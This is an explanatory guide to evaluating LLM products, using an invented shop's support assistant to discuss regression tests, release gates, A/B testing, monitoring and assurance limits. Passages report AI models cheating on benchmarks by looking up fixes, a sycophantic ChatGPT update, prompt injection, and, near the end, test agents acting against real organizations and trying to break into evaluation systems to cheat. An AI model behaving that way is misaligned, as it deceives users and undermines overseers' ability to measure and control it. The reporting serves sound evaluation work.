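Cursor, which makes a programming tool and its own models, audited runs on SWE-bench Pro, a coding benchmark, and found that in 63% of Opus 4.8 Max's successes, the model had looked up the known fix instead of working it out. After Cursor blocked access to the project's history and restricted the internet, that model's score fell from 87.1% to 73.0%. Cursor's own Composer 2.5 fell from 74.7% to 54.0%, so the gap grew from 12 points to 19. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the tasks in SWE-bench Pro are themselves broken.

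At the shop, the returns specialist can read both versions' transcripts for all 18 cases that changed. In each case, the specialist finds where the two conversations first differ and checks whether the grader applied the same standard to both. A few unchanged cases are worth reading too, because both versions may be passing for a bad reason.

### Changing the model

A new model can change quality, cost and speed all at once, so the team should decide what it will accept before it sees the results. In *Is the cheap model good enough?*, Bennett (2026) set three conditions for replacing Claude Opus 5.5 with the cheaper Qwen3.8 Flash in a programming agent. The new setup had to cost less per solved problem, solve at least as many problems and not be noticeably slower, with a target of under 15 seconds per problem.

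Bennett was checking a claim that Qwen could match the best models by working in a loop, where one call plans and another carries out the tasks. On 100 hard problems, the loop had reportedly raised Qwen's score from 84.2 to 93.0, compared with 90.4 for a single call to Claude Fable 5. One pass cost $5.76 with the loop and $61.11 with Fable. By Wang's rule, the standard error for a single run of 100 problems is about 3 points, so Qwen's 2.6-point lead over Fable is weak evidence of better quality, but the difference in cost is much clearer. Bennett's test also included Qwen without the loop, to separate the model's effect from the loop's.

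Before switching to a cheaper model, the team has to show that quality hasn't fallen too far, and a non-significant difference doesn't show that. For example, a model that would save the shop 4 cents per conversation might pass 167 cases instead of 170, fixing 9 and breaking 12. The 95% interval for the change in pass rate would run from a loss of 6 points to a gain of 3.

The shop earlier guessed the costs of different failures, which averaged about $9. At that cost, the saving is gone if the failure rate rises by more than about 0.4 percentage points. Ruling out an increase that small would take about 20,000 cases. If the only failures at stake were replies in a poor tone, at a guessed cost of $1 each, the saving would cover an increase of up to 4 points, and 200 cases are almost enough to rule out an increase that large.

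*Eval-driven development*, another account from Airbnb, by Girme, Miller and colleagues, also favours changing one thing at a time, starting with the prompt, then the model, and finally the way the model runs. Changing only the model can be unfair to the new one, because the team may have spent months fitting the prompt to the old one. The shop should also give the new model its own round of prompt changes, then compare the two complete versions on fresh cases.

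The team should track the slowest replies as well as the average response time, which can be misleading. If one reply in twenty takes thirty seconds and the rest take two, the average is only 3.4 seconds. Anthropic recommends measuring response time, cost and error rates on a fixed set of tasks. It also says that teams with evals can adopt a new model in days rather than the weeks other teams need, but it sells models and so has a commercial interest in their adoption.

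### Release gates

Many software teams use continuous integration, in which a server runs tests automatically whenever an engineer changes the code. A release gate is a test result that can stop the change from going out. The shop might use these:

| Gate | When it runs | What blocks the release |
|---|---|---|
| Code checks for double refunds and false claims of success | Every change | Any failure |
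| 80 regression cases | Every change | A case that fails most of its reruns |
| All 200 cases, paired with the current version | Each release candidate | A significant loss, or a broken case that the specialist considers serious |
| Cost and response time | Each release candidate | Going over a limit set in advance |

Noise makes it impractical to use a simpler rule that blocks any version scoring lower than the current one. If 18 of the 200 cases come out differently by chance, an unchanged assistant will score lower than before about 41% of the time. Engineers would soon ignore the gate or rerun it until the version passed.

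Blocking a version only when its loss is statistically significant causes fewer false alarms but misses more real losses. With 18 changed cases, the exact McNemar test would block an unchanged version less than 2% of the time, but it would let through about three quarters of versions that are truly 3 points worse. More cases and repeated runs reduce both kinds of error. Until the shop has them, the specialist will have to catch many of the missed losses by reading the broken cases.

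Before Airbnb releases a small patch for a specific model bug, it checks that the patch doesn't make results worse in areas that experts have reviewed, and people review outputs that the system marks as highly uncertain. Saberidokht reports that these fixes can go out the same day. Before each release, Airbnb also runs a small set of inputs through the whole production system, because parts that work separately can fail together. For example, a step that prepares the text might cut off a field that the model needs. The set includes common requests, unusual languages and cases from past incidents.

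If a case fails and then passes when the team reruns it, the failure may still be serious enough to block the release. For example, the shop should block a version of the assistant that refunds the same order twice in one of three runs.

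## Testing changes on real users and watching the product afterwards

If the invented shop's new prompt passes every release gate, the team has good evidence that the assistant's replies meet its standards, but it doesn't yet know whether customers are better off. For example, the new replies might explain the returns policy so thoroughly that customers stop reading halfway.

*Navigating the Evaluation Funnel to Optimize Iteration Speed for Recommender Systems* (Schultzberg and Ottens, 2024) distinguishes verification, which checks that a change alters the product as intended, from validation, which checks that the change has the intended effect on users. Offline evals are mainly good for verification. In the paper's example, a search engine for music and podcasts that returned only music could never succeed, so a team can drop it before any user sees it. A version that passes such checks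 may still fail with users, and a team usually needs an A/B test to find out.

### An A/B test of the support assistant

The shop's team writes down its plan before the test starts:

| Decision | The shop's choice |
|---|---|
| Unit of randomisation | The customer, so that someone who writes back gets the same version |
| Main metric | Resolution: the share of conversations after which the customer doesn't contact the shop about the same order within seven days |
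| Guardrail metrics | Money refunded, handoffs to humans, complaints, response time and cost |
| Duration | Five full weeks, plus a week to count the last repeat contacts |

Guardrail metrics are measures that the team isn't trying to improve but doesn't want to make worse. Without them, a version that refunded every customer would probably win the test despite the expense.

The main metric also needs a careful definition. In its example of a support agent, *When Can You Ship on Evals Alone?* (Schultzberg, 2026) counts a problem as resolved only if the customer neither went to a human nor wrote again within seven days. The shop leaves handoffs out of its definition because its policy sometimes requires them, and penalising them would favour an assistant that kept customers away from humans. Like the count of closed tickets, the shop's metric includes customers who gave up, so the specialist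 should read some "resolved" conversations from each version without knowing which version produced them.

About 70% of conversations currently end in a resolution, and the team wants to be able to detect a rise to 71%. A standard approximation gives the number of conversations it needs for each version:

n ≈ 16 × p(1 − p) / gain² = 16 × 0.70 × 0.30 / 0.01² ≈ 34,000

The 16 is 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)², rounded up. It gives the test an 80% chance of detecting the gain at the usual 5% significance threshold. The two versions together need 68,000 conversations, or 34 days at 2,000 a day. The team rounds this up to five weeks so that each day of the week counts equally. A 5-point gain would take about 1,300 conversations per version. The shop would get those in less than two days, but it should still run the test for a full week.

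The formula assumes that conversations are independent. If every customer had two conversations, and their results had a correlation of 0.3, the shop would need 30% more conversations, or about 44,000 per version.

A team can sometimes save time by counting only the customers a change could affect. If the new prompt helps only the 16% who ask for a human, a 5-point gain among them raises the overall resolution rate by 0.8 points, which would take about 52,000 conversations per version to detect. If the team counts only those customers, it needs about 8,400 conversations per version to find enough of them. It should identify them by their first message, because the assistant's replies could affect who asks later.

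During the test, the team should check that the split is even. If 34,600 customers got one version and 33,400 the other, the gap (4.6 standard errors) is far too large to be chance, and a bug is probably losing customers from one group. The team should also not stop as soon as the result looks good, because checking for significance once a week for five weeks raises the chance of a false positive from 5% to about 14%. Bayesian methods don't automatically solve this problem. Spotify argued in September 2026 that oversimplified Bayesian tests often lead to conclusions no better than those from repeatedly checking ordinary ones.

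Having many guardrail metrics causes the same problem as testing many prompts. With ten independent metrics, each tested at the 5% threshold, a harmless change has about a 40% chance of setting off at least one false alarm. The team can reduce false alarms by keeping the list short and deciding in advance how much worse each metric may get.

### What happens to most experiments

Spotify's May 2026 post *Better Experiments with LLM Evals* reports that only about 12% of the company's A/B tests end with a shipped improvement. Teams roll back about 42% of launched experiments because a secondary metric, such as session length, crash rate or retention, would get worse. According to the post, no offline evaluation had flagged those problems.

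Spotify's *Beyond Winning* reports the 12% figure for the two parts of the company that run about 80% of its experiments. About 64% of experiments there lead to what Spotify calls learning, which means an improvement, a detected regression, or a neutral result from a test with enough data on every metric. The rest had broken setups, collected too little data or ended early.

These figures cover product experiments in general, so they aren't success rates for language model features. Spotify's app is also mature, and many of the changes were infrastructure work not meant to improve the user's experience. The 42% doesn't measure what share of bad changes evals miss, because a change that fails its evals usually doesn't reach an experiment. Spotify also has a commercial interest in A/B tests, because it sells its experimentation platform, Confidence, to other companies. Still, the figures fit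 the Bing team's experience that most changes that look good enough to test don't improve the product.

Spotify recommends using evals to choose which changes to A/B test, and then the test to find out whether users benefit. It also recommends running the LLM judge on conversations from both groups in the test. If the judge scores the new version higher but users do no better, the judge is measuring something that doesn't matter much to them.

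### When offline evals are enough

Offline evals take hours and A/B tests can take weeks, so teams would like to skip the test when the eval result is good enough. In the November 2026 post *When Can You Ship on Offline Evals Alone?*, Schultzberg explains what a team would have to know before skipping the test.

Even if a judge agrees with experts about individual replies, the team needs to know whether past changes that raised the eval score also improved the online result, and by how much. Medical researchers have the same problem with drugs. Patients with better blood test results may live longer, but a drug that improves those results doesn't necessarily lengthen patients' lives.

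Schultzberg's method makes four main assumptions:

- The team has many past changes of the same kind, each with an eval result and an A/B result, and the next change follows the same pattern.
- The true effects of these changes, offline and online, follow a joint bell curve.
- The measurement errors average zero, are independent of one another, and have a known size.
- The LLM judge is equally accurate on the old and new versions.

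Even if all four hold, noise can hide a strong relationship. In the paper's support-agent example, differences in true eval effects explain 60% of the variation in true online effects. But the team sees only noisy estimates of both:

| | Eval results | Online results |
|---|---|---|
| Variance of the true effects | 4 | 0.09 |
| Variance added by noise | 1 | 0.09 |
| Share of the observed variance that is real | 80% | 50% |

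A team that ignores the noise will calculate 0.60 × 0.80 × 0.50, or 24%, and may give up on a useful eval. To correct for the noise, the team can subtract the noise variance from each observed variance before calculating the relationship. This works on average but needs a lot of data. In simulations with 200 past experiments, noise as large as the real variation, and a true figure of 50%, the corrected estimate was typically off by about 17 percentage points.

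The team can then set thresholds for deciding without an A/B test. In the same example, it can release a change if the eval score rises by at least 2.94 points, because the chance that the change doesn't help users is at most 10%. It can drop a change if the score falls by at least 3.02 points. 14% of changes clear the upper threshold and 6% fall below the lower one, so the other 80% still need an A/B test. If the eval explained 90% of the online variation, 57% of changes would still need one.

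The thresholds are unsafe when their assumptions don't hold. If the judge wrongly fails good replies from the new version 3 points more often than good replies from the old one, a real 2-point gain can look like a loss of 0.25 points. Combining data from different kinds of change is also risky. Schultzberg simulated one kind for which the eval explained 72% of online variation and another for which it explained 2%. For the combined data, it explained 27%. When a rule based on the combined data was applied to the second kind with a 5% risk limit, 10.6% of the changes it released didn't help users.

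The thresholds can also go out of date without anyone noticing, because a team that releases changes without A/B tests no longer learns how those changes affect users. Schultzberg proposes A/B testing a random sample of these changes anyway.

Schultzberg also tried the method on 183 headline experiments from the news site Upworthy. GPT-4o-mini rated how clearly each headline described what readers would get, and the online result was how many people clicked. The ratings explained about 2% of the variation in clicks, after correcting for noise. The method set a release threshold of 134 points on a scale where the largest possible gain was 100, so every headline would have gone to an A/B test. A clear headline isn't necessarily one that people click, so this isn't strong evidence against evals in general, but it does show that measuring the wrong quality precisely doesn't help predict the online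 result.

### Comparing evals with past experiments

The digital bank Nubank has compared its own evals with online results. *Building Customer Support AI Agents at 100M-User Scale* (Gupta, Pacheco et al., 2026) describes an agent that answers customers asking where their new bank card is. Nubank tested successive versions on real customers and measured satisfaction with the transactional net promoter score (tNPS), which is based on asking customers right after the conversation how likely they are to recommend the service.

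Versions with fewer eval failures generally had higher tNPS. The two best versions reduced failures by about 20 to 25 percentage points compared with the original, and tNPS rose by 37 points. Another version that barely reduced failures had almost no change in tNPS.

Gupta and colleagues conclude that offline evals reliably predict online results, but their evidence, though encouraging, supports a narrower claim. The original version could only search a knowledge base and transfer customers to humans, while later ones could look up deliveries and reissue cards. Evals that detect such large improvements may not detect the effect of a reworded prompt. The team also used eval scores to exclude unpromising versions, so it couldn't find out whether any of them would have done well with customers.

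The relationship also differed a lot between products:

| Nubank agent | Fall in eval failures (percentage points) | Rise in tNPS (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Card delivery | About 20–25 | 37 |
| Debt management | 3.5 | 40 |
| Credit limits | 15 and 11 on two of its evals | 4.5 |

The evals measured different things, so the falls aren't directly comparable. But a team that used the card delivery results to predict the effect of a 3.5-point fall in debt management would have expected a gain much smaller than 40.

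The invented shop can start by logging the kind of change in each A/B test, the differences in eval scores and resolution, and the standard error of both differences. Ten tests won't be enough to set release thresholds, because an observed correlation of 0.49 (explaining 24% of the variation) would have a 95% interval from about −0.2 to 0.86. The log is useful sooner for finding cases where eval scores and resolution don't move together. If the tone score rises in three tests and resolution doesn't change in any of them, the team should probably work on something other than tone.

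### Asking a model what users would do

A team can ask a language model to predict how users will behave, instead of grading replies, and treat the predictions as experimental results. Spotify's *When Can LLMs Replace Humans in A/B Tests?*, from August 2026, tested this by having GPT-4o-mini predict how often a typical reader would click on each version of the Upworthy headlines. The raw predictions recovered only 39% of the headlines' effect on real readers, so a team that relied on them would have underestimated its improvements by more than half.

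Past experiments can correct the predictions. A simple linear correction still missed the human result by 3.8 standard errors, but two machine learning methods that were more flexible came within sampling error of it. GPT-4o-mini is an old, small model, so newer ones may need less correction.

Any such correction works only if the prediction captures everything about the change that matters to users, and the relationship between predictions and behaviour is the same in the new experiment as in the old ones. A team can check both conditions on past data but can't prove them for a change it has never tested. Headlines are close to an ideal case, because the changes are all short texts and there are thousands of old experiments. The shop has neither advantage, and if it wanted to know how customers would react to an assistant that phones them, it would have no similar experiments to learn from.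 Model predictions could still help it discard weak ideas before an A/B test.

### Whether to skip the test anyway

Small products have the best reason to skip A/B tests. A shop with 100 conversations a day would need nearly two years to detect a 1-point rise in its resolution rate, but only about four weeks to detect a 5-point rise, so it can reserve A/B tests for changes that might have large effects.

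Speed matters to large companies as well. More than 58 Spotify teams ran 520 experiments in one year on the app's mobile home screen alone, and the company still struggles to test all its ideas. When teams call A/B tests costly, Spotify replies that an undetected regression can cost far more. It also accepts that some changes need less evidence than others, and suggests quick, rough tests while a team is still developing an idea.

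An A/B test may be the wrong tool for rare failures. If the assistant issues a double refund in one of every 10,000 conversations, the shop would expect three or four per version in its five-week test. That's too few to compare the versions, and each one costs the shop money. The offline check for double refunds is faster and safer.

A/B tests can reveal tradeoffs that quality evals don't measure. Photoroom's *Our Setup for A/B Testing LLMs with Millions of Users* reports that a model that does 90% of the job but is three times as fast usually leads more users to buy. The slower model would score higher on an eval of output quality. Photoroom therefore compares how many users export an image, how long that takes, and how many pay.

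The shop can release a bug fix without an A/B test if the fix passes its code checks. It should A/B test a new model or a rewritten prompt, since either could affect every conversation in ways the team hasn't thought of.

### Releasing in stages

A team can limit the damage from a bad version by releasing each new version to a few users first, whether or not it plans a full A/B test. Nubank starts new versions at 1% to 5% of traffic and watches satisfaction, error rates, handoffs to humans, and the share of customers who solve their problem without human help. Its staff can then send more traffic to the new version or go back to the old one.

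Suppose the shop's new version has a fault that affects one conversation in 200:

| Share of traffic | Conversations a day | Days | Chance that the fault has occurred by the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 20 | 2 | 18% |
| 5% | 100 | 3 | 82% |
| 25% | 500 | 2 | 99.9% |

The team can notice a fault only if it occurs and someone is looking. In the first stage, the specialist can read all 20 conversations a day, but by the last stage the team depends mostly on code checks and the LLM judge.

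The shop should choose these customers at random, because employees or volunteers may be more patient than others. It should also compare the versions within each stage instead of combining results across stages. Suppose both versions resolve 72% of conversations on Friday and 64% on Saturday, and the new version's share of traffic rises from 5% to 50% between the two days. With 2,000 conversations each day, the new version's combined rate is about 65% and the old version's is about 69%, even though the two versions did equally well on each day.

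A slow release also doesn't help much if it's difficult to go back to the old version. The shop needs to keep the old prompt, model and search settings ready to use together, and to know how to correct any refunds the new version got wrong.

### Watching the released product

After release, the shop's LLM judge grades a random sample of 500 conversations a day for missed handoffs. Suppose the true failure rate is now 5%. Given its measured error rates, the judge will flag about 12% of the sample, with a day-to-day standard error of 1.5 points.

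An alert set at two standard errors above normal would go off by chance about once every six weeks. Ten independent alerts would give a false alarm every four or five days, and staff would soon ignore them. At three standard errors, ten alerts would give a false alarm about every ten weeks, but they would also take longer to catch a real problem. If the true failure rate doubled to 10%, the stricter alert would have about a 43% chance of going off on any given day and a 94% chance of going off within five days. The shop can accept that delay for missed handoffs, but even one double refund should alert someone immediately.

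The product can also get worse because people start using it differently. In the shop's first hundred traces, 60% of refund and cancellation conversations failed, compared with 16% of the others. At those rates, if refunds and cancellations rose from 20% to 40% of conversations after Christmas, the overall failure rate would rise from about 25% to 34% with no change to the assistant. Tracking each type of request separately would show this. The team should also read conversations that don't fit any existing type, since they may be about a new product or a new kind of problem.

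Nubank uses patterns like these to decide on larger changes. For example, low satisfaction in one group of customers or more handoffs about a newly launched product might lead it to add a routine or redesign a tool.

### Customers who never complain

Ratings and complaints require no judge, but they come from a small and unusual group of users. In *Invisible Failures in Human-AI Interactions*, Potts and Sudhof (2026) studied 100,000 English conversations with ChatGPT from 2023 and 2024. Claude Opus 4.6 classified about 63% of them as containing a failure. In 79% of those, the user gave no sign that anything was wrong. Another 12% were visible failures, and 9% were mixed. Most commonly, the user just left. In other cases, the model confidently gave a wrong answer and the user accepted it.

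These percentages depend on a model's labels. Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 agreed on 94% of the labels in a sample of 10,000 conversations, but two models can share the same mistakes. 63% of the conversations contained only one user message, so those users had no later message in which to complain. In the longer conversations, the invisible share fell to 50%.

Potts and Sudhof also had four newer models answer 2,000 of the old single-message requests. The failure rate fell from 41.7% to below 10%, which is good evidence of progress. Most of the remaining failures were still invisible, but that was nearly unavoidable because no user saw the new answers.

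Customers may complain more when their own money is involved, but only if they notice the problem. A customer may even give a thumbs-up to an assistant that falsely says a refund has gone through. Ratings can also reward flattery, a problem in a ChatGPT update that OpenAI withdrew in 2025.

The shop can learn more from customers' behaviour than from their ratings. It can look for customers who write again about the same order, repeat a question in different words, ask for a human or dispute a charge with their bank. None of these proves that the assistant failed, but the conversations involved are worth reading. The specialist still needs to read a random sample of conversations without these warning signs.

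### Guardrails that act

In an A/B test, a guardrail is a metric the team measures, but in a running product, the word also means a check that can change or stop a response before it reaches the customer. For example, an eval counts the refunds that exceeded what the customer paid, while a guardrail blocks such a refund before it goes out.

Guardrails have to work in a second or two, without knowing what the customer will say next. An eval can run after the conversation ends, or even after the customer writes again a week later. False alarms also do more harm in a guardrail, where they can deny someone a refund they are owed, than in an eval, where they slightly distort a score.

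Suppose the shop used its handoff judge as a guardrail that sent every flagged customer to a human. If 5% of 2,000 daily conversations contained a missed handoff, the guardrail would catch 90 of those 100 and also transfer 152 customers who didn't need a human. The shop might accept that if its human agents had time. It would also need to check the judge's error rates again, because the judge would now be reading unfinished conversations.

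Simple code makes a better guardrail when the rule is exact. Nubank makes its action-taking tools safe for an agent to call twice, because language models sometimes retry a call when the first result is unclear. The shop can build its refund tool the same way, so that a repeated call returns the original confirmation without paying the refund again. Nubank's agent also transfers the conversation to a human if it can't get the data it needs, has low confidence in its reply, or meets a situation its instructions don't cover.

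### From behaviour to benefit

A product can keep its users and change what they do without improving their lives. Three global development organisations, the Agency Fund, the Center for Global Development (CGD) and IDinsight, wrote the *Generative AI Evaluation Playbook* for tools such as maths tutors and advice services for farmers. A CGD policy brief on the playbook, also titled *Generative AI Evaluation Playbook* (2026), warns that technical teams often overlook a product's impact, while people who evaluate impact may neglect the technology.

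The Playbook has four levels, which *About this playbook* presents as a progression. The last two columns of the table below give examples of what a team might measure.

| Level | Question | Farming adviser | The invented shop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Does the AI system perform as intended? | Correct advice about a crop disease | Correct returns policy |
| Product | Does it engage and retain users? | Farmers come back with new questions | Customers choose the chat over the phone |
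| User | Does it change what people think, feel, know or do? | Farmers treat the disease differently | Customers send items back in time |
| Impact | Do people with access have better outcomes? | Larger harvests or higher incomes | Customers get their money back sooner |

Success at one level doesn't guarantee success at the next. A farmer might follow correct advice but lose the harvest to drought. High engagement can even be a sign of failure, since a customer may open the chat four times about one refund.

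CGD has used Digital Green's FarmerChat to illustrate the four levels. In December 2026 CGD announced case studies of other teams in *How Five Organizations Evaluate Their AI Tools*, after organizations using the Playbook asked to see how their peers applied it.

To measure impact, a team has to compare people who have the product with similar people who don't. An A/B test of two versions can't do this, because both groups have an assistant. The UK government's *Guidance on the impact evaluation of AI interventions* says the main principles of impact evaluation are the same for AI as for any other government programme. But AI products change quickly, which *AI RCTs Are Booming* (Wani, 2026) describes as a distinct problem for randomised trials. A trial that follows farmers for a full season may end up measuring a version that is no longer in use.

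IDinsight's *Adapting evaluation strategies in the era of generative AI* proposes a cycle to deal with this. A team first makes sure the product works, then runs an impact evaluation to get a baseline. It improves the product with A/B tests, using faster substitute measures where necessary, and repeats the impact evaluation once the product, its users or the world has changed enough. The substitute measures have the same weakness as offline evals. For example, farmers' knowledge might predict their incomes in the first evaluation but not after the product changes.

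J-PAL's *AI Evidence Playbook* notes that completed impact studies of AI are still scarce. An online shop can run such a study more easily than most organizations because its outcomes can be measured in days rather than seasons. It could send a random 5% of customers straight to a human and compare how long each group waits for its money.

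## What a passing evaluation does not show

Everything the invented shop has measured so far helps its team improve the assistant. Suppose the shop's bank asks for evidence that the assistant won't pay refunds to the wrong people. The bank wants assurance, which means justified confidence that a system will behave acceptably in use, based on reasons that others can inspect. The team learned a lot when the pass rate on its 200 cases rose from 80% to 85%, but that rise gives the bank little assurance because the bank is worried about future conversations, including some with people trying to steal money.

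### How much a clean test rules out

The specialist checks 300 random conversations and finds no refund to the wrong person. The true rate could still be above zero. If it were 1%, all 300 conversations would be clean about 5% of the time (0.99³⁰⁰), so 1% is the 95% upper bound on the failure rate. In general, the bound p after n clean cases is the solution of:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, or p ≈ 3/n

| Clean cases | 95% upper bound | Failures a day at the shop (2,000 conversations) | Failures a day at 100,000 conversations |
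|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3% | Up to 59 | Up to 2,950 |
| 300 | 1% | Up to 20 | Up to 1,000 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | Up to 2 | Up to 100 |
| 300,000 | 0.001% | Up to 1 every 50 days | Up to 1 |

To show that a failure affects fewer than 1 conversation in 100,000, a team needs about 300,000 test cases with no failures. If one case fails, the team needs about 474,000 cases in total.

Someone also has to grade all the conversations. A judge with the same 8% false alarm rate as the handoff judge would wrongly flag about 24,000 of 300,000 good conversations, and the specialist would need 400 hours to clear them at a minute each. The judge might also miss some real failures, which would make the bound too low.

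These figures assume that the cases are independent. If the 300 cases are 60 customer messages, each worded five ways, the bound could be as high as 5% instead of 1%. Live failures also come in clusters. A wrong policy document affects every customer who asks about that policy until someone removes the document, so 300 conversations without a failure on Tuesday are weak evidence about Wednesday.

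The formula also holds only if future conversations resemble the tested ones. But customers ask about different things after Christmas, a trick for getting free refunds can spread on a forum, and each new prompt or model changes the product. If the shop releases a new version every two weeks, each version handles only 28,000 conversations. Even if the team checked all of them and found no failures, the bound would be about 1 in 9,000. The team can count evidence from earlier versions only if it can explain why the latest change couldn't have affected refunds.

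### OpenAI's sycophantic update

On April 24 and 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, that made it noticeably more sycophantic. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI's first account of the problem.

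OpenAI's longer account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), describes how the company came to release the update. The offline evals generally looked good, and the small number of users who tried the model in an A/B test seemed to like it. Some expert testers reported that its behaviour "felt" slightly off, but they were mostly concerned about tone and style, and nobody flagged sycophancy. OpenAI decided to launch because of the positive signals from users. By Sunday, April 27, it was clear that the model was not behaving as intended. OpenAI changed the system prompt that night and began a full rollback the next day.

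OpenAI's release process had no evaluation for sycophancy, even though its published guidelines for model behavior discourage it and its researchers were studying related problems. OpenAI then gave its testers' unease less weight than metrics that couldn't detect the problem. The A/B test counted thumbs-up ratings, which OpenAI had also started using to train the model. A model trained to please people tends to do well on such a test whether or not it helps them.

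OpenAI also thinks several changes that had each looked beneficial alone may have caused the problem in combination. A team that tests its changes one at a time, as several guides recommend, still has to test them together.

Afterwards, OpenAI began adding sycophancy evaluations to its release process. It committed to blocking launches over issues such as deception or personality, even when A/B test results look good. It also planned to give hands-on testing more weight and, for some releases, to let volunteers try the model before launch.

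OpenAI doesn't report how often its testers had felt uneasy about updates that turned out fine, so this case doesn't show that a tester's unease should always stop a release. A team can learn how reliable its own testers' reservations are by writing down each one before a release and checking later which were right.

### Two drops in Claude's quality

In August and early September 2025, three infrastructure bugs at Anthropic intermittently made Claude's answers worse. The Decoder's *Anthropic explains recent Claude quality drop* describes requests sent to the wrong servers, outputs containing odd characters or broken code, and a fault that selected lower-quality responses too often. In the worst hour, 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4 were affected, according to InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025).

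Users noticed the decline in Claude's output before Anthropic's evals detected it. Willison, in *Anthropic: A postmortem of three recent issues*, quotes the company's admission that its evals "simply didn't capture" the degradation, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. Anthropic's privacy rules also made it harder for engineers to examine the conversations users were complaining about. The company's incident log, *Model output quality* (2025), shows that it did not discover until September 12 that one bug had also affected Opus 3.

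An intermittent fault is easy to miss in an average. Suppose the invented shop's supplier had a fault that affected 16% of conversations and raised the rate of missed handoffs in them from 5% to 10%. The overall rate would rise only to 5.8%. The share of conversations that the shop's judge flags would rise by about 0.7 percentage points, less than half the standard error of the shop's daily sample.

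Monitoring the live service was the step that failed in this case. Anthropic said it would make its evaluations more sensitive and run them continuously on its production systems.

In spring 2026, users complained again, this time about Claude Code and two related products. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, published in April, traces the complaints to three changes:

| Change | In effect | Why testing didn't stop it |
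|---|---|---|
| Lower default reasoning effort, to shorten waits | March 4 to April 7 | Evals showed slightly worse results, and Anthropic accepted the tradeoff |
| Clearing old reasoning from sessions idle for over an hour | March 26 to April 10 | A bug kept clearing it on every later turn, but only in those sessions |
| A prompt instruction to keep replies short | April 16 to April 20 | Weeks of testing showed no regression, but a broader set of evals later showed a 3% drop |

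Broader evals would have revealed the problem with the prompt instruction. They wouldn't have helped with the change to reasoning effort, because Anthropic had already measured the resulting loss and misjudged how much users would mind. Code reviews, automated tests and employees' daily use did not reveal the bug. Two unrelated internal experiments made it harder to reproduce, and engineers took over a week to confirm the cause.

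The remedies from 2025 probably wouldn't have been enough either. The API was working normally in 2026, and the faults were in the product that Anthropic had built around it. Anthropic has since had more of its staff use the exact public version. It also runs a broad set of evals on each model whenever it changes Claude Code's system prompt. Changes that might make the model less capable now get a longer trial and a gradual release.

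The shop's evaluation has the same weakness, because each test conversation finishes within a few minutes. A customer may ask about a return at breakfast and continue the conversation after work, so some test cases should include a long pause.

### Failures nobody listed

A test can find only the failures that its graders recognize. Suppose the shop's assistant reads out the delivery address to anyone who gives an order number. The refund is correct, the tone is kind and the policy is right, so the conversation passes every check. The specialist may not notice the problem, because the customers in these conversations are hearing their own addresses.

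Three hundred clean conversations therefore put an upper limit only on the rate of failures that the specialist would have noticed. A larger sample doesn't reveal a problem that nobody looks for. Somebody with a different background might see it in the first ten conversations, so the shop should occasionally have a security engineer or a privacy lawyer read some traces.

OpenAI's experience with sycophancy is slightly different, because people at the company had already discussed the risk, but it wasn't among the things to check before a release. The shop can guard against this by going through its old complaints, incident reports and design notes, and seeing which of the problems in them have a test.

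### Customers who attack the assistant

A random sample of traffic shows how often ordinary customers run into a failure, but an attacker looks for the failure and then repeats it. If each new wording of a request has one chance in 1,000 of getting an undeserved refund, ordinary customers will rarely get one. Someone who tries 1,000 wordings has a 63% chance of finding one that works, and can then use it on every order.

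An attacker can also put text in the delivery notes, emails and product reviews that the assistant reads, and the model may treat that text as an instruction. This is called prompt injection. A test set made from customers' messages won't include it.

Testers who play the attacker often measure how much effort a successful attack takes instead of how often attacks succeed. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) has recorded how long its experts need to find a universal jailbreak, a general way around a model's safety rules. According to the government's announcement, *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, that time rose roughly 40-fold between model generations, from minutes to several hours.

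This is good progress, but an attacker who can reuse the result can still justify several hours of work. The figure also measures protection against a different kind of request. The supplier trains the model to refuse dangerous requests, such as those for help with weapons, but has never seen the shop's refund policy, so the shop itself has to test that part of the product by attacking it.

### What an average can hide

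Suppose the shop compares two versions of the assistant over 10,000 conversations each:

| | Version A | Version B |
|---|---|---|
| Curt replies, at $1 each | 500 | 290 |
| $400 refunds to the wrong person | 0 | 10 |
| Pass rate | 95% | 97% |
| Cost of the failures | $500 | $4,290 |

Version B has the higher pass rate but costs the shop more than eight times as much. A test on 200 random conversations has only an 18% chance of including any of the wrong refunds. Some harms are also hard to express in money, such as giving a customer's address to their violent former partner.

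Some of Van der Maden's interviewees worked on a system that transcribes clinical conversations, where an error could reverse a diagnosis. A 1,000-word transcript that leaves out a single "not" could do this even though 99.9% of its words are right.

Averages over single attempts also hide inconsistency. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that are easy for people, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions came in families of four closely related versions. The best five models were right 96% to 98% of the time on a single try, but on average they were consistently right across repeated attempts and related versions for only 85.8% of the families.

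Those five models could all answer every family of questions some of the time, but not reliably. Across the 18 models, the gap between answering at least once and answering consistently ranged from 7.6 to 80.1 percentage points.

Kelly and colleagues built the exam from questions that at least one of five models had got wrong, so these rates don't apply to easy questions in general. Visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, so a support assistant that handles only text may do better than these rates, but one that judges photos of damaged goods may not. The questions also involved no tools and only one turn each, whereas handling a refund involves tools and more than one turn.

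### Agents whose actions reach beyond the test

In July 2026, AISI ran a cybersecurity challenge 122 times with several models, asking agents to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. AISI gave the agents access to the real internet, because real attackers have it, and turned off some safety filters. AISI's *Incident Report* describes 10 runs in which an agent took unsanctioned action against real people and organizations. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) counts nine such runs out of 43 for Claude Mythos 5, one of the models tested.

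A grader that checks only whether an agent retrieved the data would miss all of this. AISI found out because its security team noticed unusual data transfers out of its systems. AISI contained the incident within about an hour of discovering it.

AISI describes a separate cyber test that was impossible to solve because of a setup error. The model tried so persistently to cheat that it ran code on an outside service to try to get into AISI's evaluation systems. The attempt set off a security alert but did no damage. AISI treats its counts of cheating as lower bounds, since its monitor may miss some cases.

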